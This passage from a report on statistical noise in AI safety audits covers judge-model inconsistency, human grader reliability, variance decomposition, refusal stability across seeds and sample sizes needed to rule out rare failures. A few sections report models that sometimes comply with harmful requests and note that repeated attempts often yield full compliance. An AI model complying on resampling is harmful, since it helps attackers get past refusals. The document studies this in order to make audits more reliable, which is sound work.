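The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few questions were near the mean. The medians for the two judges were 4% and 6%. GPT-4o mini never changed its verdict on 8 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini never did on 10. Each judge also had 8 questions with flip rates above 20%. One question reached 56%, which is possible because a tie counts as a third outcome. Most of the unstable questions involved coding, writing or reasoning.

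The flip rate understates how often two gradings conflict. Suppose a question has two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%. Two gradings disagree when exactly one of them goes against the majority, which happens with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%.

These figures come from a stress test in which the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality (average scores 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10) and both judges were small models from one provider. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so the judge did not always receive the same input. A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time on a fixed prompt, but it would have a flip rate near 50% in this experiment. Some of the 13.6% may therefore come from a stable bias toward one position.

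Judges in safety studies have been more consistent. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judge models which of two replies was safer, for 2,303 pairs on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. When they repeated the task at temperature zero, between 0% and 5.7% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), a frontier model sorted each response into categories that included refusal, five times at temperature zero. The five verdicts differed for 0.38% of responses to harmful prompts and 0.04% of responses to harmless ones. Another 2.70% of responses got no valid verdict in any of the five passes, usually because the judge's answer didn't fit the required format, and the researchers excluded them. An auditor should report such exclusions, since they can change a failure rate by more than the inconsistency does.

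The rates in these studies run from under 1% to over 25%, and much of that range is probably due to how close the choices were. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that a small disturbance can change a verdict only if the judge already rated the two options about equally. Most replies are plainly refusals or plainly not, whereas two good answers to a writing task can be nearly equal in quality, so inconsistency depends on the outputs as well as the grader.

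### What inconsistency does to a failure rate

Changed verdicts can cancel out in the total. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran their judges, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but the win rates it gave the audited models moved by only 0.5%. Win rates moved by less than 1% for all 11 judges.

Grading inconsistencies cancel out less well when failures are rare. Suppose a grader's usual verdict is "fail" for 15% of outputs, and each grading departs from the usual verdict 5% of the time. More verdicts will change from pass to fail than from fail to pass, because passes are more common, so the expected failure rate is 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 18.5%. Regrading the outputs will give about 18.5% again, and the auditor may conclude that the figure is sound.

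A majority of three gradings differs from the usual verdict only 0.7% of the time, which lowers the expected failure rate to 15.5%. Two auditors using the same judge on the same outputs could therefore report failure rates 3 points apart because one took a single verdict and the other took a majority. In practice, departures cluster on borderline outputs, so the size of this shift is hard to predict. An audit report should at least give the number of gradings behind each verdict.

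### Different judges, same text

After 50 trials per question, little randomness remains in a judge's most common verdict, but the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* still agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions (76%, kappa 0.51). In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1 mini called a tie where GPT-4o mini picked a winner.

*MÖVE* measured both inconsistency and disagreement. It ran GPT-4o mini ten times on a sample of outputs, and separately had judges from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral score the same 200 outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between GPT-4o mini's runs was 0.04 to 0.05, while the standard deviation between judges was 0.10 to 0.22. When these are squared to get variances, inconsistency accounts for just under a fifth of the variance between judges on faithfulness (whether an answer stays true to its source) and about 6% on the metric where the judges agreed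 least. This assumes that the other two judges are as consistent as GPT-4o mini, the only one rerun.

Most of the remaining variance seems to come from the judges applying different standards. GPT-4o mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link outright, whereas Llama 3.3 accepted links inferred from the source. Rerunning either judge would not make them agree.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* used more judges and more texts. Models from seven providers read 1,946 transcripts of earnings calls, in which company executives answer analysts' questions, and scored each on 13 measures. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.32 for integrity. Each model scored each transcript only once, so the study can't separate disagreement specific to particular texts from regrading noise.

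In one of these calls, executives of the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited that discussion and scored the company's political risk at 0.75, while Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned it but gave a score of 0. They differed over whether tariffs count as political risk, which someone has to settle by defining the term. The models' confidence did not help find such cases. When both models in a pair were at or above their usual confidence, the average correlation fell slightly, to 0.48.

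A difference in strictness between judges can change scores without changing the ranking, so whether it matters depends on the audit's purpose. In *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, a second judge graded the same 57 safety transcripts more strictly than the first. The two judges' scores were within one point for 93% of transcripts, and both judges ranked the chatbots in the same order.

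### How often people contradict themselves

Researchers rarely check whether human graders would repeat their own verdicts. Abercrombie and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported such a check. Many of the others had no need for one, but 56 is still very few.

They then ran their own test, in which crowdworkers labeled 50 items in each of four tasks. Two weeks later, 16 of the workers labeled the same items again. In the task closest to safety grading, deciding whether a text was offensive, people repeated their own label 74.4% of the time. The average over all four tasks was 74.2%.

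Different people agreed with each other on 68.3% of the offensiveness labels, not much less than they agreed with themselves. To see what this implies, let $p$ be the probability that a given person calls a given item offensive. Two independent labels from the same person differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Averaged over many people, the two kinds of disagreement are related by

$$D_{\text{between}} = D_{\text{within}} + 2\operatorname{Var}(p),$$

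where $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is the variance of $p$ from person to person. Here $D_{\text{between}}$ is 31.7% and $D_{\text{within}}$ is 25.6%. By this calculation, inconsistency alone would produce about four fifths of the disagreement between people, leaving one fifth for stable differences of opinion. Among the judge models in *MÖVE*, inconsistency was the minor part.

The four-fifths figure may not carry over to a real audit. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, there were only 16 participants, and some crowdworkers may not have been paying attention. Trained safety graders with a detailed rulebook could well do better. Two earlier studies that Abercrombie's team reviewed found that people became less consistent as more time passed between rounds. A second round on the same afternoon would partly test whether graders remember their first answers.

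A smaller experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had similar results. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the task after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where their first preference had been slight. The researchers therefore tested their models only on comparisons where people had found one response much better.

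Human inconsistency also limits how closely a judge model can match human labels, but this limit is higher than the rate at which people repeat their own labels. If a person repeats 74.4% of their labels and every item is equally uncertain, that person gives their usual answer about 85% of the time. A judge that always gave the person's usual answer would match about 85% of single labels. An auditor who sees 80% agreement between a judge and one human grader should check how consistently that grader labels the same items twice before attributing the disagreement to the judge.

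### Temperature zero, majority votes and clearer rubrics

Setting the judge's temperature to zero reduces inconsistency but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, with one question still at 50%. The paper attributes the remaining flips to numerical nondeterminism and similar effects on the provider's servers. The random order of the answers may also contribute, since a judge that chooses by position changes its verdict whenever the order changes.

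Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that switching off sampling makes judges less accurate. On SummaC, it left their judges 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate against human labels than an average single run. None of those drops exceeds the standard deviation between runs, so the evidence is weak. A better reason for caution is that a judge at temperature zero may return the same verdict on a borderline output every time, so the auditor has no sign that it was borderline.

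Majority voting has better support. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiments, taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single grading matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. The majority of about 3 gradings was enough to match it 90% of the time, and 11 gradings were enough for 95%.

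Eleven gradings are needed because the flips are concentrated in a few questions. If every question had the average flip rate of 13.6%, a majority of three would reach 95%. With a flip rate of 40%, a majority of 11 still gives the less common verdict about a quarter of the time. For the 15 least stable questions in the study, even 50 gradings did not reach 95%.

Grading every output 11 times is therefore wasteful. An auditor can grade each output a few times, grade it more times if the grades are split, and report it as uncertain if they stay split. A few unanimous grades make a high flip rate less likely, but they don't prove that the output is clear-cut.

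The evidence on clearer rubrics is less encouraging. One measure in *Same Text, Different Numbers* had an explicit rule: count the specific items in a text, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words. It had the lowest agreement of the 13 measures, with a correlation of 0.23. The median item count ranged from 12 to 100 across models, and the models' word totals ranged from a tenth of the true number to more than double it. Replacing those totals with the true word count raised the correlation to 0.47.

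Newer models followed the rule better. The correlation between OpenAI's and Google's models on this measure was 0.37 in the main study and 0.61 when the researchers repeated it on 250 calls with models from September 2026. A program would still be better for any step that consists of counting.

Rewording a rubric can also change verdicts without making the rubric clearer. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two prompts with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that neither adding worked examples nor asking judges to reason step by step made them more reliable. Narrowing the task may help more. In *MÖVE*, judges scoring factual correctness reached an alpha of 0.68 on short answers to questions but 0.55 on summaries, where they had more room to differ over what counts as accurate. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggested replacing "which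 reply is safer?" with specific questions, such as whether a reply contains misinformation, but did not test this.

The usual remedy for disagreement between judges is to average their scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, the average of seven models ranked texts reliably (a coefficient of at least 0.80) on ten of the 13 measures, but its absolute scores met that threshold on only five. An auditor reporting a failure rate needs absolute scores, so averaging judges is a weaker safeguard for a failure rate than for a ranking.

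### Consistent judges that are wrong

A judge model can repeat its scores exactly and still judge poorly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judge models, which each scored 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100, with nine people who scored the same responses. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama was more consistent but less accurate, scoring responses 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 for Qwen. The nine people agreed closely with each other, so noise in the human scores can't explain the mismatch.

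Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found an error of this kind in safety grading. They copied a reply, added an apologetic refusal to the front of the copy, and asked each judge which version was safer. The correct answer was a tie, because the rest of the reply was unchanged and any harmful content was still there. Mixtral 8x7B, the only judge whose verdicts never changed in the rerun, favored the apologetic version by a net 40 percentage points, and GPT-4 Turbo favored it by 97. A jury of three judges with partly opposing biases did better than most single judges, but the apology still swayed it.

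Regrading alone would not have exposed that error, but an auditor can look for it by making the same kind of edit to a sample of stored transcripts.

Stored outputs also contain only the answers that the audited model happened to give. *EMPATH* notes that its single set of chatbot replies leaves variation between runs unmeasured, though a user might get a safe reply once and a harmful one the next time. If the two auditors exchange transcripts and both graders find 12% failures in one set and 18% in the other, the auditors can rule out a difference in grading as the cause of the gap. To learn whether the model's randomness caused it or the provider changed the system between the audits, they will need new outputs.

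## Experiments that sample the model again

To measure output variance, an auditor keeps the grader fixed and has the model answer each prompt many times. The best grader is an answer key or a program, such as unit tests that run the model's code. It always gives the same verdict on the same output, so if the verdicts on one prompt change, the outputs must have changed. The auditor should collect the outputs close together in time, because if the provider updated the model partway through, the effect would look like randomness.

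The two auditors who found 24 and 36 failures need this experiment to learn how much two audits of one unchanged model would normally differ.

### Splitting the variance in two

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a score into a part from the questions and a part from the model's randomness. If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is the score on prompt $x$ with random draw $\epsilon$, the law of total variance states that

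$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term measures how much prompts differ in their average score over all possible outputs. Wang calls this data noise, and it is the prompt component from measurement theory. The second term, which Wang calls prediction noise, is the variance in score among outputs to the same prompt, averaged over the prompts. When the grader is a program, prediction noise is the output variance. Wang credits Evan Miller's *Adding error bars to evals* (2024) with applying this decomposition to language models.

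When verdicts are pass/fail and prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the first term is the variance of the $p_i$ and the second is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. If 60 of the 200 prompts again fail half the time and the rest never fail, the two terms are 0.0525 and 0.075.

An auditor needs at least two outputs per prompt to estimate the variance between prompts separately from the output variance. The variance of the prompts' average scores overestimates the variance between prompts, because each average still includes some randomness from the outputs. With $K$ outputs per prompt, the auditor must subtract $1/K$ of the output variance to correct for this. With five outputs, the uncorrected figure in the example would be 0.0675. Adding prompts doesn't remove the error. When Wang drew five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, leaving out the correction produced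 errors of about 70% in the data variance between two models, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### Comparing audits on the same prompts

Two audits that share a prompt list can be compared prompt by prompt, which statisticians call a paired comparison. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}[A-B] = \operatorname{Var}[A] + \operatorname{Var}[B] - 2\operatorname{Cov}[A,B].$$

The covariance is positive when both audits tend to fail on the same prompts, and it reduces the variance of the difference. If both audits tested one unchanged model with one grader, the differences between prompts cancel completely and only twice the output variance remains. In the example, that gives a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.075/200}$, the 2.7 points found earlier. If each auditor drew ten outputs per prompt, the standard error would fall to 0.9 points. A gap of 6 points would then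 be almost seven standard errors, so the auditors could rule out the model's randomness as the explanation, leaving their graders and the served configuration as possible causes.

Wang shows how much this matters on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of the problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 12 points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces the required gap to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to 2 to 4 points.

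The combination works well because prediction noise is usually the larger part of what remains after pairing. On MATH500, the standard error from prediction noise was typically more than twice that from data noise. It was about six times as large for two models trained from the same starting checkpoint and tested on software tasks. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 made data noise dominant instead of prediction noise, but the total stayed about the same.

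Wang also found that when two models of similar ability each give one answer per question, the standard error of their difference is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $N$ the number of questions. Readers can calculate this from a published score. But all of Wang's data came from tests with right and wrong answers, and the formula would greatly overstate the noise in a safety audit where the model either always fails or never fails on each prompt.

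### The prompts used, or all prompts like them

Whether differences between prompts count as error depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the similar questions the test might have contained. The report compares methods for estimating both, using 22 models and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite).

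Evaluators commonly compute a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, where the choice of questions isn't a source of error. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not in general. Benchmark accuracy is the relevant quantity for two auditors who share a prompt list.

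The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that estimate each model's capability and each question's difficulty. These regressions give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. They also separate the variance between questions from the variance within each question.

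The tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and the other about whether a logical argument is valid. On the table task, the models' results were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. A rerun would therefore reproduce more of the individual results on the table task, a difference that the average scores don't show.

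### How often agents repeat their results

Randomness has more opportunities to affect the results of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. In each task, an agent repairs a reported fault in real software, and unit tests check the repair. Each model was paired with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperatures, and each of the 12 combinations was run ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across combinations, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

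The spread was just as large at temperature zero, because of numerical nondeterminism. In one pair of runs, the model Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the quantity being measured. On one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero. An auditor who chooses zero for a steadier score may get one that doesn't describe the model as people use it.

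When outputs vary, the reported result can depend more on the rule for combining them than on chance. An auditor might report the average success rate, the share of tasks with at least one success in five attempts, or the share with five successes. The figures below come from Bjarnason and colleagues' study and from two others that repeated each task five times, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) and *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. The tasks differ, so the rows are not a ranking of the models.

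| Agent | All five succeed | Average | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, 500 software tasks | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral 2, 500 software tasks | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet, 87 tasks | 13.8% | 19.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 computer tasks | 84.0% | 87.2% | 88.0% |

GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model in the table, hardly varied between runs. It got full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six. Based on these counts, chance would move its score by about 1.3 points from run to run. An auditor who ran it once and applied the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage would have estimated 4.7 points.

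Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of this steadiness. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, outcome consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t).$$

The measure equals 1 when every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds half the time. Because $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$ is the variance of the outcomes on one task, the measure is output variance on a reversed scale. It scores an agent too high when the auditor has run it only a few times. A task with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but its expected score with five runs is 0.2, so auditors can compare scores only when they used the same number of runs.

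A stable overall pass rate is poor evidence that a model behaves consistently on individual tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome. About 24 tasks went from pass to fail, and as many went from fail to pass.

Rerunning only part of the test can also mislead auditors. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found that repeats tended to go worse than the original run when the original was recorded as a success, and better when it was recorded as a failure. Across all tasks, the two effects nearly canceled. Suppose one of our auditors reran only the 30 prompts that had failed in an audit of the 60 uncertain ones. About 15 would fail again, and the auditor might conclude that the provider had fixed half the problems when nothing had changed. The auditor should rerun the whole list or a random sample of it.

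### Does a model refuse every time?

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted the 70,080 responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The share of prompts whose five responses did not all fall in the same category was:

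| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 20.1% | 22.8% |

Pooling all 20 settings raises the range to 18–28%, partly because 20 responses have more chances to include an exception than five do. A flip rate means little without the number of responses per prompt, because a prompt that produces compliance 5% of the time would show mixed results in 23% of five-response tests and 64% of twenty-response tests.

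The instability was concentrated in requests where the rule is unclear. In the detailed analysis of Llama 3.1, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Many flips were only between refusals and partial answers, so counting partial answers as refusals reduced the average pooled flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%.

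Larger models can be much more consistent on flagrantly harmful requests. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse and sent each one five times to 19 models at temperature 0.7. A program looked for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of each response. Seven models refused all 75 times, including GPT-5.5 and the four Claude models. Every Claude refusal came from a content filter, so the Claude results show the consistency of the system Anthropic serves, not of the model weights.

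Other models refused only some of the time. Qwen3 Next 80B refused 36 times out of 75, which could mean that it always refuses about half of the prompts or that it refuses every prompt about half the time. The counts for each prompt are worth publishing because a developer would need to close a gap in the model's training in the first case and make the model more consistent in the second.

Using a program as the grader removed grader inconsistency from this test, but not grader error. On 150 responses that a panel of three judge models had also graded, the program missed four hedged refusals. If a model refuses every time but in different words, a program that recognizes only some of the wordings will make the model look inconsistent.

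### Rare failures

Randomness causes the sharpest disagreements when failures are rare, because one auditor may see a failure and the other none. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time and each auditor draws 20 outputs. The chance that an auditor sees no failure is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. The chance that exactly one of the two sees any is

$$2 \times 0.358 \times 0.642 = 0.46.$$

So in 46% of such pairs of audits, one auditor would see the model fail and the other would not, even though the graders are identical and the model is unchanged. Both auditors would see a failure in 41% of pairs, and neither would in 13%.

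An auditor who sees no failures can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of $n$ clean outputs would be $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
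| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

An auditor who samples 20 outputs and sees no failures can rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. If a failure occurs in 5% of outputs, the chance that exactly one of two auditors sees it falls from 46% with 20 outputs each to 9% with 59 each. An auditor who sees one failure needs 93 outputs in total, rather than 59, to rule out a 5% failure rate.

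These numbers are valid only if the outputs are independent. Broadwater (2026) makes the same assumption in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, which uses a method that sends identical safety prompts repeatedly and counts the failures. Broadwater warns that repeated outputs may be correlated because of conditions on the provider's servers, in which case the calculated uncertainty is too small. Models with similar scores on three outputs per prompt at temperature zero could have substantially different failure rates when more outputs were sampled. The larger test also included higher temperatures, which may explain some of the difference.

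The calculation also covers only the prompts that the auditor repeated. Weidener and colleagues report that a model with 75 refusals out of 75 has a true refusal rate of at least 95.1%, which is reasonable for the 15 prompts they ran five times each. But if each model tends to treat a given prompt the same way every time, the repetitions add little information about other prompts of the same kind. In the extreme case, the test amounts to 15 observations, and the same formula gives a lower limit of about 80%.

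A low average failure rate may not stop an attacker. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses. Among those 454, the median expected number of attempts needed to get full compliance was two.

### Wording mistaken for randomness

Two auditors may test for the same behaviour with differently worded prompts. If each repeats only their own wording, their error bars will be narrow but won't include the effect of the wording. Within one audit, that effect behaves like an offset, though averaging over several wordings reduces it.

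Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured both sources. They asked 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, on subjects such as religion and national pride. To measure sampling noise, they repeated one wording with ten seeds. To measure the effect of wording, they kept the questions and varied the system prompt in 30 ways, combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. They then compared the two with the spread between models:

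$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}.$$

Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, so noise was larger than the differences that researchers interpret as cultural. The authors acknowledge that adding standard deviations overstates the combined noise. Some of the 49 ratios might fall below 1 if the variances were added instead.

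Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, a distance comparable to that between countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B only 0.1 units. The wording of the question also mattered. For the question about God, the median ratio was 0.95 with the survey's wording, "How important is God", but 1.45 in an earlier version of the study that used "the role of God".

The study cleanly separates the two sources only for the open models, which answered the 30 variants at temperature zero. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at their providers' default temperatures and gave one answer per variant, so their spread across wordings includes output variance. The study also records zero seed noise for Claude, because Anthropic's API has no seed setting, and treats that zero as a lower bound. An auditor can estimate the output variance by drawing several outputs for each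 wording, then subtract it with the same correction that Wang uses for prompts.

Refusal rates can be even more sensitive than survey answers. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of their biology prompts. Across all the system prompts, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 points for two Claude models and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for three models from other companies. For models like those three, a difference in system prompts could easily produce the 6-point gap between our two auditors.

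Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring rather than the model. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that GPT-4o's results may be noisy partly because their software parsed some answers as different due to their format. *Flaw or Artifact?* described this kind of scoring artifact.

### When the fixed grader is a judge model

No program can decide whether a reply gives meaningful help with a cyberattack, so most safety audits use a judge model. If the judge grades each new output only once, its inconsistency adds to the measured variation between outputs, and the auditor will attribute that inconsistency to the audited model.

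Larsen identified some of these cases using prompts that produced five responses identical to the last character at temperature zero, so any difference between their labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 and 9 of 154 (5.8%) for Qwen 2.5. It therefore caused at least 9 of the 81 flips that the study recorded for Qwen at temperature zero. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the rest of the 876 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81, but responses that vary may be harder or easier to grade than those that don't. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

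The large difference between the two models shows that an auditor can't measure a judge's inconsistency on one model's outputs and apply the figure to another's. Keeping only the responses on which two judges agree doesn't solve the problem either. In Larsen's data this lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%, but the filter may also have discarded borderline outputs on which the model's behavior did vary, and it keeps any errors the judges share.

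The judge may contribute little to the variation in scores when a program determines much of the score. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, combines program checks with judge scores. When it ran one agent five times, the program checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score, mostly because the agent completed some tasks in only some of the runs.

An auditor who uses one judge throughout can estimate how much of the variance comes from the judge's inconsistency by having it grade the same outputs again. Suppose the verdicts are pass/fail, two fresh outputs to the same prompt get conflicting verdicts 15% of the time, and two gradings of the same output conflict 4% of the time. The variance is half the conflict rate in both cases, so the auditor can subtract the rates, leaving 11 points for differences between the outputs. Those 11 points include the interaction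 between the judge and the outputs, which regrading by one judge can't separate out.

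## Experiments that vary outputs and graders together

An auditor needs several judges to score the same set of several outputs for each prompt. Otherwise, the auditor can't separate the differences between outputs from a judge's reactions to particular outputs. This crossed experiment also measures every source of variation on the same scale, so the auditor can see which is largest.

### Five judges and ten answers per question

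Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times each. The same five models then graded every answer from 1 to 10, for a total of 20,000 scores. The researchers repeated the experiment on MindEval, in which a model counsels simulated patients over ten turns, with 50 scenarios and five conversations per scenario.

If an auditor asks $n$ questions, draws $m$ answers to each and has $K$ judges from a pool of $K_{\text{tot}}$ grade every answer, the variance of the average score is

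$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_\beta}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma^2_\gamma}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}.$$

The components are the differences between questions ($\alpha$), the output variance ($\beta$), the judges' offsets ($\gamma$) and a residual ($\varepsilon$). Only the judge term has no $n$ in it. The estimates for MT-Bench, with one column per audited model, were:

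| Component | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
| Outputs | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Judge offsets | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |
| Judges' share of one score | 22% | 18% | 21% | 29% | 26% |
| Judges' share of the 80-question average | 96% | 95% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

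The last row assumes one judge and one answer per question, the usual way to run MT-Bench. Judge choice then accounts for over 94% of the variance in every model's average score, although it is never the largest source of variance in a single score. This is because averaging over 80 questions divides the other variance components by 80 but does not reduce the variance from the judge's offset. For GPT-5.2, the judge's share of the variance is 21% with one question, 73% with ten and 96% with 80.

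Two auditors who picked different ones of these judges could get very different results. GPT-5.2 averaged 7.91 when Qwen graded it and 9.71 when Gemini did, with 95% intervals of only ±0.16 and ±0.11.

The output variance estimates of zero for Gemini and Claude are doubtful. Zhu and colleagues estimate output variance by taking the spread among a model's answers to the same question and subtracting the residual. That residual includes each judge's particular leniency on each question, which is the same for all ten answers and so adds nothing to their spread. Subtracting it makes the estimate too low by about a fifth of the question-by-judge component. If that component made up half of Claude's residual, the estimate would be 0.08 too low, which is more than the whole estimate for GPT-5.2. The paper concludes that stronger models give more deterministic outputs, but part of that pattern may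 come from the method. The error is far too small to change the judges' share of the average.

### Why rotating the judges works

Suppose an auditor can afford five judge calls per question. The auditor could collect one answer and have all five judges grade it, or collect five answers and send each to a judge picked at random. Zhu and colleagues propose a third option, which they call CyclicJudge: collect five answers and give one to each judge in turn. With $B$ calls per question, and leaving out the question term that all three share, the variances are

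$$V_{\text{all}} = \frac{K_{\text{tot}}\,\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}, \qquad V_{\text{random}} = \frac{\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\gamma + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}, \qquad V_{\text{rotation}} = \frac{\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}.$$

With five calls per question, using all judges on one answer cancels their offsets, but the auditor sees only one draw from the model. Random assignment gives five draws, but some judges come up more often than others, so their offsets don't cancel. Rotation also gives five draws and uses each judge equally often, so the offsets cancel. For Qwen, the variance is 0.0070 with all judges on one answer, 0.0067 with random assignment and 0.0044 with rotation.

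The second-best design depends on the audited model. With five judges, grading each answer five times beats random assignment only if the offset variance is more than four times the output variance. That was true of GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude on MT-Bench, but not of Qwen or Llama.

Zhu and colleagues also drew 5,000 resamples of their MT-Bench scores and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

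| Allocation | 5 judge calls per question | 50 judge calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge grades everything | 51.3% | about 50% |
| Random judge for each answer | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| All five judges on each answer | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20.0% | 0.2% |

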